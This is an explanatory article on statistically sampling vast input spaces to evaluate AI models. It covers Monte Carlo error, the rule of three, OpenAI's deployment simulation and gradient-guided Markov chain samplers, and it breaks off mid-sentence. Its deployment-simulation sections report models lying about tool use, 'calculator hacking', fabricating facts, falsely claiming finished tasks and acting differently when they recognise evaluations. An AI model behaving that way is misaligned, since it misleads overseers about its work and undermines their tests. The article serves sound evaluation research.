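# Sampling huge discrete input spaces to evaluate AI models: methods, coverage and limits

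## Why huge input spaces have to be sampled

Evaluating an AI model means running it on inputs and recording how it behaves. An image classifier or a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could run, so evaluators test a sample and infer how the model behaves on the rest. Most of the sampling methods are older than modern neural networks. Engineers used them to estimate how often a bridge would fail in an earthquake, and physicists used them to count the states of a magnet. Machine-learning researchers have since adapted them.

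Huge input spaces have to be sampled because they contain too many inputs to list. A black-and-white image of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 pixels with two settings each, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible images. A computer can list them all, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) did so for a small classifier in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*. At 10,000 images a second, this takes under an hour. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard training set, are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images.

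Text input spaces are also too large to enumerate. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10¹¹⁷ sequences of 25 tokens (roughly a sentence) and about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100. A machine that checked a billion sequences a second would need 10¹⁰⁸ seconds for the 25-token space, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Faster hardware would hardly help, since every extra token multiplies the work by 50,257. Small spaces remain useful for checking a sampler's accuracy. In *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues trained a toy language model on strings of eight digits, a space of 10⁸, and compared their sampled results with a full enumeration before moving on to GPT-2.

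### What an evaluation makes claims about

The input space is the full set of inputs that an evaluation makes claims about, such as all sequences of 25 tokens. The reference distribution gives each of those inputs a probability. In the classifier study, Liu and colleagues give every image the same probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) mostly draw tokens according to their frequency in English text, Spanish text or Python code. The choice of distribution determines what an average or a failure rate means.

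An output value is a single number that the model assigns to an input. For a classifier, it may be the logit, the raw score for the predicted class. For a language model, it is often the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability.

A failure is an input on which the model does something the evaluator has defined beforehand as bad. Wu and Hilton write this as C(M(x)) = 1, where the model M turns the input x into an output and the test C returns 1 if the output has the property being tested for, and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, the property was simply that the model ranks one particular token first as the continuation. The failure probability p is the chance that an input drawn from the reference distribution is a failure.

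This definition assumes that the same input always gets the same output. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the distribution of inputs that elicit harm from the distribution of answers to one fixed input. The arithmetic below covers both cases, where a draw is an input in the first and a complete answer in the second.

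### Averages, tails, counts and existence

Evaluators ask quite different things of the same space, and a method that answers one question well can be useless for another.

Evaluations commonly estimate an average, such as the share of digits that a classifier labels correctly. A tail question concerns the probability of a failure too rare to turn up in an ordinary test. Such failures matter because models are used at large scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per message would occur about 2,500 times daily.

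A count question is about how many inputs receive each output value. The answer is the output distribution, a histogram over the whole input space. It can show, for instance, whether a classifier gives confident scores mainly to digits or mainly to noise. Finally, an evaluator may want to know whether any bad input exists. In work on autonomous systems, Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three related goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search that finds a failure may reveal nothing about how probable failure is.

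### Direct Monte Carlo and its error

The simplest way to answer a question about an average or a tail is direct Monte Carlo, which means drawing inputs independently from the reference distribution, running the model on each, and averaging the results. Mirzaei (2024), in *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method*, introduces the idea with snakes and ladders. A formula for the length of a game is extremely hard to find, but a program can play 10,000 games and average their lengths, which gives about 44 rolls of the die. About 34% of those games end within 30 rolls, which gives an estimate of the probability that a game is that short.

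Each draw scores 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not, so the score has mean p, the failure rate, and variance p(1−p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is √(p(1−p)/n).

That expression does not include the size of the input space. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) call it the method's main strength that its accuracy depends on neither the number of dimensions nor the shape of the failure region. If a model fails on 30% of inputs, 10,000 draws estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point, whether the space holds 10⁸ inputs or 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A huge space is therefore not really an obstacle to estimating averages, provided that the evaluator can draw from the reference distribution.

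Rare failures are where the method becomes expensive. Take p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 100,000. The standard error is about 0.000003, which looks excellent until one notices that it is three times p. The useful measure is the relative error, the standard error divided by p:

relative error = √((1−p)/(np))

For small p, the relative error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in the sample. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, which means about 10⁸ draws at p = 10⁻⁶. Liu, Didier and colleagues suggest on the order of 10⁶ samples for an event of probability 10⁻⁵, which would produce about ten failures and a relative error near 30%. That is enough to estimate the order of magnitude of p, but little more.

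With fewer draws, the estimate is usually zero. In the example with 100,000 draws, the chance of seeing no failure is about 90%. Wu and Hilton point out that a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. To get true values for testing their own methods, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each input distribution. At the bottom of the range they studied, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ comes up only about four times in that many draws, so even the "true" value has a relative error of nearly 50%.

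### What a run without failures shows

An estimate of zero is still informative. If the failure probability is p, then n independent draws all pass with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this probability at 5% or more is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n draws without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

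The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero in series of more than 30 patients. The range of rates it leaves open can matter a great deal. *The First Positive* (2022) applies the rule to a diagnostic test with no false positives in 13,000. Every positive result is correct if the false-positive rate is zero, but only 1.7% are correct in the article's setting if the rate is at the upper limit of 3/13,000.

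| Failure probability p | Draws to estimate p within 10% | Failure-free draws to put the 95% limit at p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 100 billion | about 3 billion |

Bounding a rate thus takes about one-thirtieth as many samples as measuring it, but the number needed still grows as 1/p. Kaur (2026) applies this to safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A clean result on 299 prompts excludes a harm rate of 1% at the usual 5% level. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that, but it is nearly uninformative about rarer harms. A clean result on all 520 prompts barely distinguishes a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, since it is 77% as likely at the first rate as at the second.

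The bound holds only if the draws are independent and come from the reference distribution. A benchmark is usually a list that somebody compiled, so the bound then covers only a population of prompts that the list fairly represents. The judge, the person or program that decides what counts as a failure, also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, lists how thoroughly events were detected as the first question to ask about a report of zero events. If a judge recognises only half of the failures, the limit on the true rate doubles to 6/n.

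### Why a clean sample leaves existence open

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 million random sequences of 25 tokens, each equally likely, and the model passes every time. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on p of 3 × 10⁻⁸. Under equal weights, p is the fraction of all possible sequences that fail, so the model could still fail on about 10¹¹⁰ sequences.

Now suppose that exactly one sequence is bad. The chance that 100 million draws include it is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, so a clean run is practically equally likely whether or not the bad input exists, and no feasible increase in n changes this. Kaur similarly argues that, when the question is whether a model can produce a harmful output under any procedure, the output's absence from a test is nearly uninformative at any sample size, while one reproduced case is strong evidence. A count of zero begins to support non-existence only when the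 sample approaches the whole population, as *Missing data as data* argues with the example of burglary reports from 99% of a city. An evaluator can test nearly all 5 by 5 images, but not nearly all sentences.

A determined person may be able to break a model in an afternoon even if its failure probability under the reference distribution is tiny. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing inputs from that distribution. Once they find such an input, it is as useful to them as any other, even if its probability under the reference distribution is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

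An evaluator can also sometimes know the probability of an outcome well without being able to find a single input that produces it. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard scrambling function whose 256-bit results look random. The probability of a particular output is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible.

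### Energy, Markov chains and importance sampling

Tail and count questions can be answered by drawing inputs not only from the reference distribution, then correcting for the change. Almost all methods for doing this use the same three ideas, which can be shown with an image of two black-or-white pixels. The possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. In this example, each has a probability of 1/4 under the reference distribution, and 11 is the only failure.

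An energy-based model gives each input x a score g(x) and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising: q(x) = exp(g(x)/T)/Z. Physicists call −g(x) the energy, so low energy means high probability. The temperature T controls how strongly the distribution favours high scores, and Z is the sum of exp(g(x)/T) over the whole space. Suppose the exponentiated scores of the four images are 1, 2, 2 and 5. Then Z is 10 and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Nobody can compute Z for 10¹¹⁷ sequences, but the ratio of two inputs' probabilities is still easy to compute because Z cancels.

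Markov chain Monte Carlo samples using only those ratios. It builds a Markov chain, which is a random walk in which the next step depends only on the present position. Each step picks a random pixel of the current image and proposes to flip it. The flip is accepted if the new image has a higher weight, and otherwise with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. A proposed move from 01 to 11 is always accepted, while one from 11 to 01 is accepted two times in five. In the long run the walk spends half of its time at 11 and a tenth at 00, matching their probabilities under q. Successive positions resemble each other, so a thousand steps give less information than a thousand independent draws, and in a large space the walk may stay in one region for a very long time.

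Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution q and multiplies each result by the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the reference probability of x. In the example, half of the draws from q land on 11, and each counts for 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the average is 0.25, the correct failure probability. The variance per draw is 0.0625, against 0.1875 for direct Monte Carlo, so a third as many draws give the same precision. Beck and Zuev state that, for this to work, q must give some probability to every failure that the reference distribution can produce. They also show that the ideal proposal is the reference distribution restricted to the failures, and that a single draw from it would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods use approximations, and a poor approximation can be worse than no reweighting.

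## Choosing the input space and the weight of each input

A failure rate is a weighted average over inputs, so it changes when the weights change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions about medicine doses and to 0.001% of all other questions. If a fraction s of the questions concern doses, the overall failure rate is

p = s × 1% + (1 − s) × 0.001%

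| Users | Share of dose questions | Overall failure rate | Share of failures that involve doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pharmacists | 1 in 2 | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 99.9% |
| General public | 1 in 100 | 0.011% (1 in 9,100) | 91% |
| Programmers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011% (1 in 91,000) | 9% |

The failure rate on the pharmacists' questions is about 450 times the rate on the programmers'. A test of 10,000 questions would find about 50 failures with the pharmacists' mix and probably none with the programmers'. The mix can also change which of two models has the lower failure rate. A second model that fails on 0.5% of dose questions and 0.1% of the others has a failure rate of 0.3% among pharmacists, lower than the first model's 0.5%, but its rate among the general public is 0.104%, more than nine times the first model's.

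An evaluator who reports how many inputs receive a given output value has also chosen to weight all inputs equally, perhaps without noticing. This is because the count equals the size of the space multiplied by the probability of that value when all inputs are equally likely.

### Equal weight for every input

Equal weights are a natural starting point for someone who does not know which inputs a model will receive. Liu and colleagues treat every input in the space as equally important, an assumption physicists call the principle of equal a priori probabilities. They criticize ordinary test sets because people choose the inputs. A benchmark covers the kinds of input its designers thought of, but users of a public chatbot can type anything. Under equal weights, no designer decides which questions are relevant, and an input nobody foresaw is as likely to be sampled as a familiar one.

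Almost all of these inputs are noise that nobody would send. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with the smallest GPT-2 model, sequences of 25 tokens were hard to understand once their average NLL per token exceeded 5. A sequence with an average NLL of 5 has a probability of e⁻¹²⁵ under the model, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The probabilities of all sequences add up to 1, so at most about 2 × 10⁵⁴ sequences can be that probable, out of about 10¹¹⁷ in the whole space. Understandable text therefore makes up at most about one part in 10⁶³ of the space. A uniform sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none, so its failure rate would measure how the model handles gibberish.

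Even when all inputs have equal weight, the result still depends partly on the designer's choices, such as a sequence length of 25 tokens. The set of texts also depends on the model's vocabulary. Meta's early Llama models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than GPT-2's, and the two vocabularies split text differently, so "all sequences of 25 tokens" is a different set of texts for each model.

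### Restricting the space to an NLL band

One fix is to keep equal weights but shrink the space. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a method for comparing two language models, keeps only the sequences whose NLL under a model falls within a chosen range. This excludes sequences of random tokens, which get a high NLL, and still nobody has to write test questions.

The range also needs a lower limit, because the most probable sequences are hardly language either. One Llama 2 sample with an NLL of about 2.26 is little more than "the" and "you" repeated. The range is 2 to 4 for GPT-2 at 25 tokens, 4 to 5 for GPT-2 at 100 tokens, and 3.5 to 4.5 for the Llama models at 25 tokens. These limits still depend on the designer's judgement, because the researchers set them so that the samples inside included understandable text. In their earlier work, OmniInput, the limits also depended on how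 many sequences people had time to label.

The upper edge probably matters most. By the calculation above, the maximum possible number of 25-token sequences below a given NLL grows about twelvefold for every 0.1 added to the limit. If the actual number grows at a similar rate, most of the sequences in a band lie just under its upper edge. Raising that edge from 4.0 to 4.1 would then mean that most of the sequences in the band are ones the evaluation previously excluded.

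The evaluator also has to choose which model's NLL to use. *Model-diff* gives the example of the line "i=i+1", which is an ordinary instruction to a model trained on code and a false equation to one trained on mathematics. If each model defines its own band, the two models are tested on different inputs, and a fair comparison has to correct for that. A band also excludes improbable inputs that somebody might send on purpose, such as a nonsense string that an attacker has found to work. Finally, NLL does not measure how often people send a text. The standard wording of a software licence has a low NLL because it is highly predictable, but few people type it into a chatbot.

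### Independent tokens and templates

Wu and Hilton draw each token independently, according to its frequency in real text, which gives common words more weight without requiring a language model. This produces a product distribution, in which a sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "the" makes up 5% of English tokens, a 25-token sequence has a 72% chance of containing it, compared with 0.05% if all tokens were equally likely.

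Such a distribution makes it easy to draw billions of samples and to compute the exact probability of any sequence, so it is useful for checking one estimation method against another. But it ignores word order. "The dog bit the man" is exactly as probable as the same tokens in any other order, so most samples are jumbles of common words, and the failure rate on them is a poor guide to what users will experience.

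Templates produce readable inputs instead. A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "Can a patient aged [age] take [drug] with [drug]?" With 80 ages and 500 drugs, this template yields 20 million questions. The evaluator sets the probability of each filling and can later see which ages or drugs cause the failures. The weakness is that the space contains only questions that fit a template somebody thought to write.

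A less obvious weakness is the fixed part of the sentence. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which Llama-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. An evaluator who puts 20 million questions in a single format varies the drugs but not the format, which may matter more. Adding formats helps only if the evaluator also knows how often people use each one.

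### Replaying real conversations

Logs of real use supply both the inputs and their weights, since common questions appear in them more often. But these logs record how people used an older model, while the developer wants to know about a new one before releasing it.

OpenAI addresses this problem with deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team removes identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations and picks user messages from them at random. It keeps only the part of each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix). The candidate model, the one awaiting release, then writes the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks them for 20 known kinds, from hateful content to lying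 about the use of tools. The share of answers with a given fault is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same checks on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to much of ChatGPT use, but not to all use of OpenAI's models.

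The team publicly registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and publicly registered a revised set on 20 April. This was after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the revised forecasts were still blind to the results. Some of these forecasts were very close and others were far off, as the following rates per 100,000 answers show.

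| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) predicted a sharp fall in calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate instead tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. The median error was much smaller, a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for GPT-5.4 and retrospective forecasts for earlier releases.

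To find the cause of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in conversations from its own traffic. Since these conversations came from the right model, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Using the previous model's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own changed the estimates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. This is good evidence that conversations from one release can stand in for those from the next, at least when the models are as similar as these. A model with new abilities might attract quite different requests.

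Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less computation than simulation. For GPT-5.4, simulation scored better than this no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the true rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. So simulation is worth the extra computation mainly when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

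### Comparison with deliberately hard prompts

OpenAI also tests its models on Challenging Prompts, a set built from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence. In ordinary use, the rate of disallowed violent content was 13.7 per 100,000 answers, or about 0.014%. The choice of prompts may account for most of this 1,200-fold difference. For non-violent wrongdoing, the model had no failures on the challenging prompts but a rate of 11.4 per 100,000 answers in ordinary use.

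Hard prompts could still be useful for forecasting if their failure rates rose and fell with the real ones. Williams and colleagues tested this on disallowed content, using the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the hard prompts predicted it in 7. In three of the six cases they missed, the hard prompts showed no change because no model ever failed on the extremism prompts.

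To forecast the size of the rates from hard-prompt scores, the team fitted a line through the results of three earlier models. Simulation was more accurate than these forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 6 of 9 categories. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team does not count it as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

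Real conversations are also useful because models often recognise artificial tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of conversations, real or simulated, as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the cases in each group of conventional tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all had lower success rates in safety evaluations of agents than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Success rates moved in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. If a model behaves differently in a test, its measured failure rate on each kind of input is wrong, and reweighting the kinds of input cannot correct it.

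### The lowest rate a simulation can detect

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%.

An audit can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a certain rate. After the release of GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. It had assumed beforehand that there would be at most ten, and that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%) would occur about 20 times on average in that sample, and the probability of it occurring fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. For ten such behaviours, the chance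 of missing at least one is therefore no more than 5%. The audit thus rules out new kinds of misbehaviour above that rate, provided that it is as sensitive as the team assumed. The only evidence for that sensitivity is that a retrospective audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common in that model.

Agents, which carry out tasks with tools, are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI therefore uses another model to imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and other records, a model asked to identify the real session mistook the simulated one for it 49.5% of the time,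 close to chance. When the imitating model lacked those records, the figure was 11.6%.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot use ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that volunteers created in 2023 and 2024 by chatting with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, estimates based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

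Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that using WildChat as a substitute gave errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. That fits the age and style of the conversations. About two-thirds of them had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. WildChat is good enough to estimate roughly how often a chatbot misbehaves in conversation, but not to judge agents.

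### Reliability for a particular user

Even a perfect log gives an average over all the users in it. Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model and a particular group of users together, because two groups using the same software can encounter its faults at very different rates. The argument comes from traditional software engineering, where the reference distribution is called the operational profile. The opening example has three such profiles, one for each group of users. Users may also differ in what they count as a failure, since an answer that satisfies one person may be useless to another.

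Zhao illustrates the point with a 1984 study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. For language models, Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's requests were like the first test and 20% like the second, about 84% of the answers would be correct, compared with about 62% if the proportions were reversed.

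This limits what deployment simulation results mean more than it counts against the method. OpenAI can use a failure rate for ChatGPT as a whole to estimate how many bad answers its service will give, but a hospital pharmacy needs the rate for its own questions. In principle, the developer could report failure rates by kind of request and let each customer weight them by its own mix of requests, but there would be too little data on rare kinds. If 1 in 10,000 conversations concerns doses, a simulation of 100,000 contains about ten of them, and even if all ten answers are correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 26%. Zhao also warns that reweighting cannot make up for requests that are missing from the sample entirely. OpenAI's sample, for example, has no requests from ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

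Zhao's own proposal is a research programme that nobody has yet tested as a whole. It would require a profile for each group of users, but records for small groups are sparse and privacy rules restrict their use. It also does not cover deliberate attacks, for which Zhao recommends adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

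## Moving through discrete inputs with gradient-guided Markov chains

Since a uniform sample of token sequences contains practically no readable text, samplers that need inputs with high output values draw from the energy-based distribution

π(x) = exp(f(x)/T)/Z

where the score f(x) is now an output value, such as a logit or the negative of the NLL. If the reference distribution r(x) is not uniform, the evaluator can add T log r(x) to f and proceed in the same way.

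A language model can generate samples from its own distribution one token at a time, so sampling from that distribution requires no Markov chain. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) explains why other targets are harder. Once f includes anything else, such as a classifier's score, the probability of the next token depends on a sum over all possible continuations, which has too many terms to compute. The same problem arises at any temperature other than 1.

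### The acceptance rule

The standard solution is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Let q(x′|x) be the probability of proposing x′ when the chain is at x, and A(x→x′) the probability of accepting that proposal. Once the chain's positions follow π, they continue to do so if moves from x to x′ are as frequent as moves from x′ to x:

π(x) q(x′|x) A(x→x′) = π(x′) q(x|x′) A(x′→x)

This condition, detailed balance, fixes only the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities:

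R = exp((f(x′) − f(x))/T) × q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)

Z has cancelled. Every rejection wastes a run of the model, so the rule sets the larger of the two acceptance probabilities to 1, which gives A(x→x′) = min(1, R). The earlier two-pixel example was the special case where q is the same in both directions.

If the chain can also get from any input to any other, its samples follow π in the long run, whatever the proposal q. Metropolis-Hastings samplers therefore differ only in the choice of q, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes. That choice determines how long the chain takes to converge, which can range from a minute to longer than is practical.

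### Why random changes are mostly wasted

The simplest proposal changes one random position to a random value. If ten of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would fit at a given place in a sentence, a random replacement will be one of them about once in 5,000 tries, and the sampler will reject nearly all the others. Du and colleagues describe this method's acceptance rate on text as near zero.

Gibbs sampling avoids rejections by computing the exact probability of every possible value at one position, given the rest of the input, and drawing a value from that distribution. For GPT-2, this means scoring 50,257 sequences to update a single token, and the update may still leave the token unchanged. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, give the example of an image of a handwritten digit, where almost every pixel belongs to the background and will almost certainly keep its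 value. The pixels likely to change lie along the edge of the digit, which is in a different place in each image.

A better proposal would look at all the single changes available from x and favour the good ones. Favouring them in full proportion to exp(f(x′) − f(x)) goes too far, because the chain rushes uphill to inputs from which it would hardly ever propose the way back, and the acceptance rule penalises that. Taking the exponential of half the difference solves the problem. If T is 1 and S(x) is the sum of these weights over all single changes from x, then

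R = exp(f(x′) − f(x)) × [exp((f(x) − f(x′))/2)/S(x′)] ÷ [exp((f(x′) − f(x))/2)/S(x)] = S(x)/S(x′)

Everything cancels except the two sums, which are usually similar because x and x′ are neighbours. The remaining obstacle is that computing the weights exactly requires scoring every possible single-token change, and a sequence of 25 GPT-2 tokens has about 1.26 million of them.

### Gibbs-with-Gradients

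Grathwohl and colleagues replace those evaluations with one gradient. Neural networks compute f with formulas that also accept values between the permitted ones, so software can calculate how fast f would change if each input value moved slightly. Multiplying that slope by the size of a discrete change gives an estimate of its effect. Their sampler, Gibbs-with-Gradients, repeats these steps:

1. Compute f(x) and its gradient at the current input.
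2. For every possible single change i, estimate the resulting change in f, called dᵢ. For a pixel that is 0 or 1, dᵢ is the gradient if the pixel is 0 and minus the gradient if it is 1.
3. Choose one change with probability proportional to exp(dᵢ/2).
4. Compute f and the gradient at the new input x′, and from them the probability of proposing the reverse change.
5. Accept x′ with probability min(1, R), using the true values of f. Otherwise stay at x.

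At temperatures other than 1, f/T takes the place of f throughout.

A simple example is a strip of five pixels, each 0 or 1, where f is twice the number of neighbouring pairs that match. This is a small version of the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. A pair with values a and b contributes 2(1 − a − b + 2ab) to f, and differentiating this formula gives the gradient. For the strip 11000, three pairs match, so f is 6.

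| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Estimated change in f after a flip | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Exponential of half the estimate | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Probability of proposing the flip | 12.8% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 4.7% | 12.8% |

The two pixels at the edge between the 1s and the 0s receive 70% of the proposals. If the sampler proposes flipping pixel 2, the result is 10000, and f is still 6. From 10000, the weights for flipping the five pixels are 2.72, 1, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.37, so the probability of proposing the reverse flip is 1/4.36, or 23%. R is therefore 0.23/0.348 = 0.66, and the sampler accepts the move about two times in three. It sometimes rejects the move even though f is unchanged, because from 10000 it proposes 00000 more often than it proposes returning to 11000. Averaged over all five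 flips, the sampler accepts 68% of its proposals from 11000, against 46% if it picked pixels at random. The advantage is much greater for an image with hundreds of background pixels.

The estimates are exact in this example but not in a neural network, where errors affect only the speed because step 5 uses the true f. Grathwohl and colleagues proved that, for a two-dimensional Ising model with weak coupling, the method is at least about 67% as efficient per step as the exact version, however large the grid. It also needs far fewer evaluations. For text, however, Du and colleagues found that applying the plain estimate to every word in the vocabulary led to near-zero acceptance, because most words are too far from the current one for a slope to be informative. Adding a penalty for distance between the words' numerical representations (embeddings) made the method usable.

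A gradient can also contain no information. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022) gives an example in which a variable can be −1 or 1, and f follows a sine curve with its trough at one value and its peak at the other. The slope is zero at both values, even though one can be 55 times as probable as the other.

### The discrete Langevin proposal

Gibbs-with-Gradients changes one position per step, which is slow when an input has to change in many places. Zhang and colleagues adapted a method for continuous variables, Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient and adds random noise. Their discrete Langevin proposal draws a new value v for every position i at once, with probability proportional to

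exp(½ gᵢ (v − xᵢ) − (v − xᵢ)²/(2α))

where gᵢ is the gradient at position i and the step size α controls how strongly the proposal discourages large changes. Since each position has its own separate formula, a computer can draw all of them in parallel from a single gradient.

On the strip 11000 with α = 0.5, the edge pixels each flip with probability 27%, the two end pixels with 12% and pixel 4 with 5%. About 40% of proposals change nothing, 42% flip one pixel and 19% flip two or more. The gradient's prediction is wrong when both edge pixels flip. Each flip alone would leave f unchanged, so the gradient predicts no loss, but together they give 10100, where only one pair matches and f is 4 lower. The acceptance rule accepts this move only 6% of the time. Large steps therefore work well when positions hardly affect one another, but badly when they interact as strongly as the words of a sentence.

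Some users skip the acceptance step to save computation. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting error vanishes as α shrinks if f is quadratic, as in the Ising model, and stays small if f is nearly quadratic. But Du and colleagues proved that, for the same quadratic targets, the time the chain needs to forget its starting point grows exponentially as α approaches zero. An uncorrected chain is therefore either biased or impractically slow. In *Adjusted Scores for Discrete Langevin Algorithms*, Gissler, Saremi and Bach (2026) remove part of the problem by replacing the gradient with a quantity computed from the actual effect of flipping each bit. The error then shrinks to zero with the step size for a wider class of targets, if the bits influence one another weakly. For a neural network, however, calculating these effects generally takes a separate run for each bit, which gradients were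 meant to avoid. An evaluator who needs correct counts or probabilities should keep the acceptance step.

### Parallel tempering

Both proposals are local, so if the readable inputs form separate groups, such as recipes and computer code, a chain may have to pass through gibberish to get from one group to another. At a low temperature, it will almost never cross. At a high temperature, it crosses easily but spends most of its time in the gibberish. Parallel tempering runs chains at several temperatures and occasionally proposes swapping the current inputs of two chains.

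Suppose that a cold chain at temperature T₁ holds x₁ and a hotter one at T₂ holds x₂. Applying the Metropolis-Hastings rule to the pair gives a swap probability of

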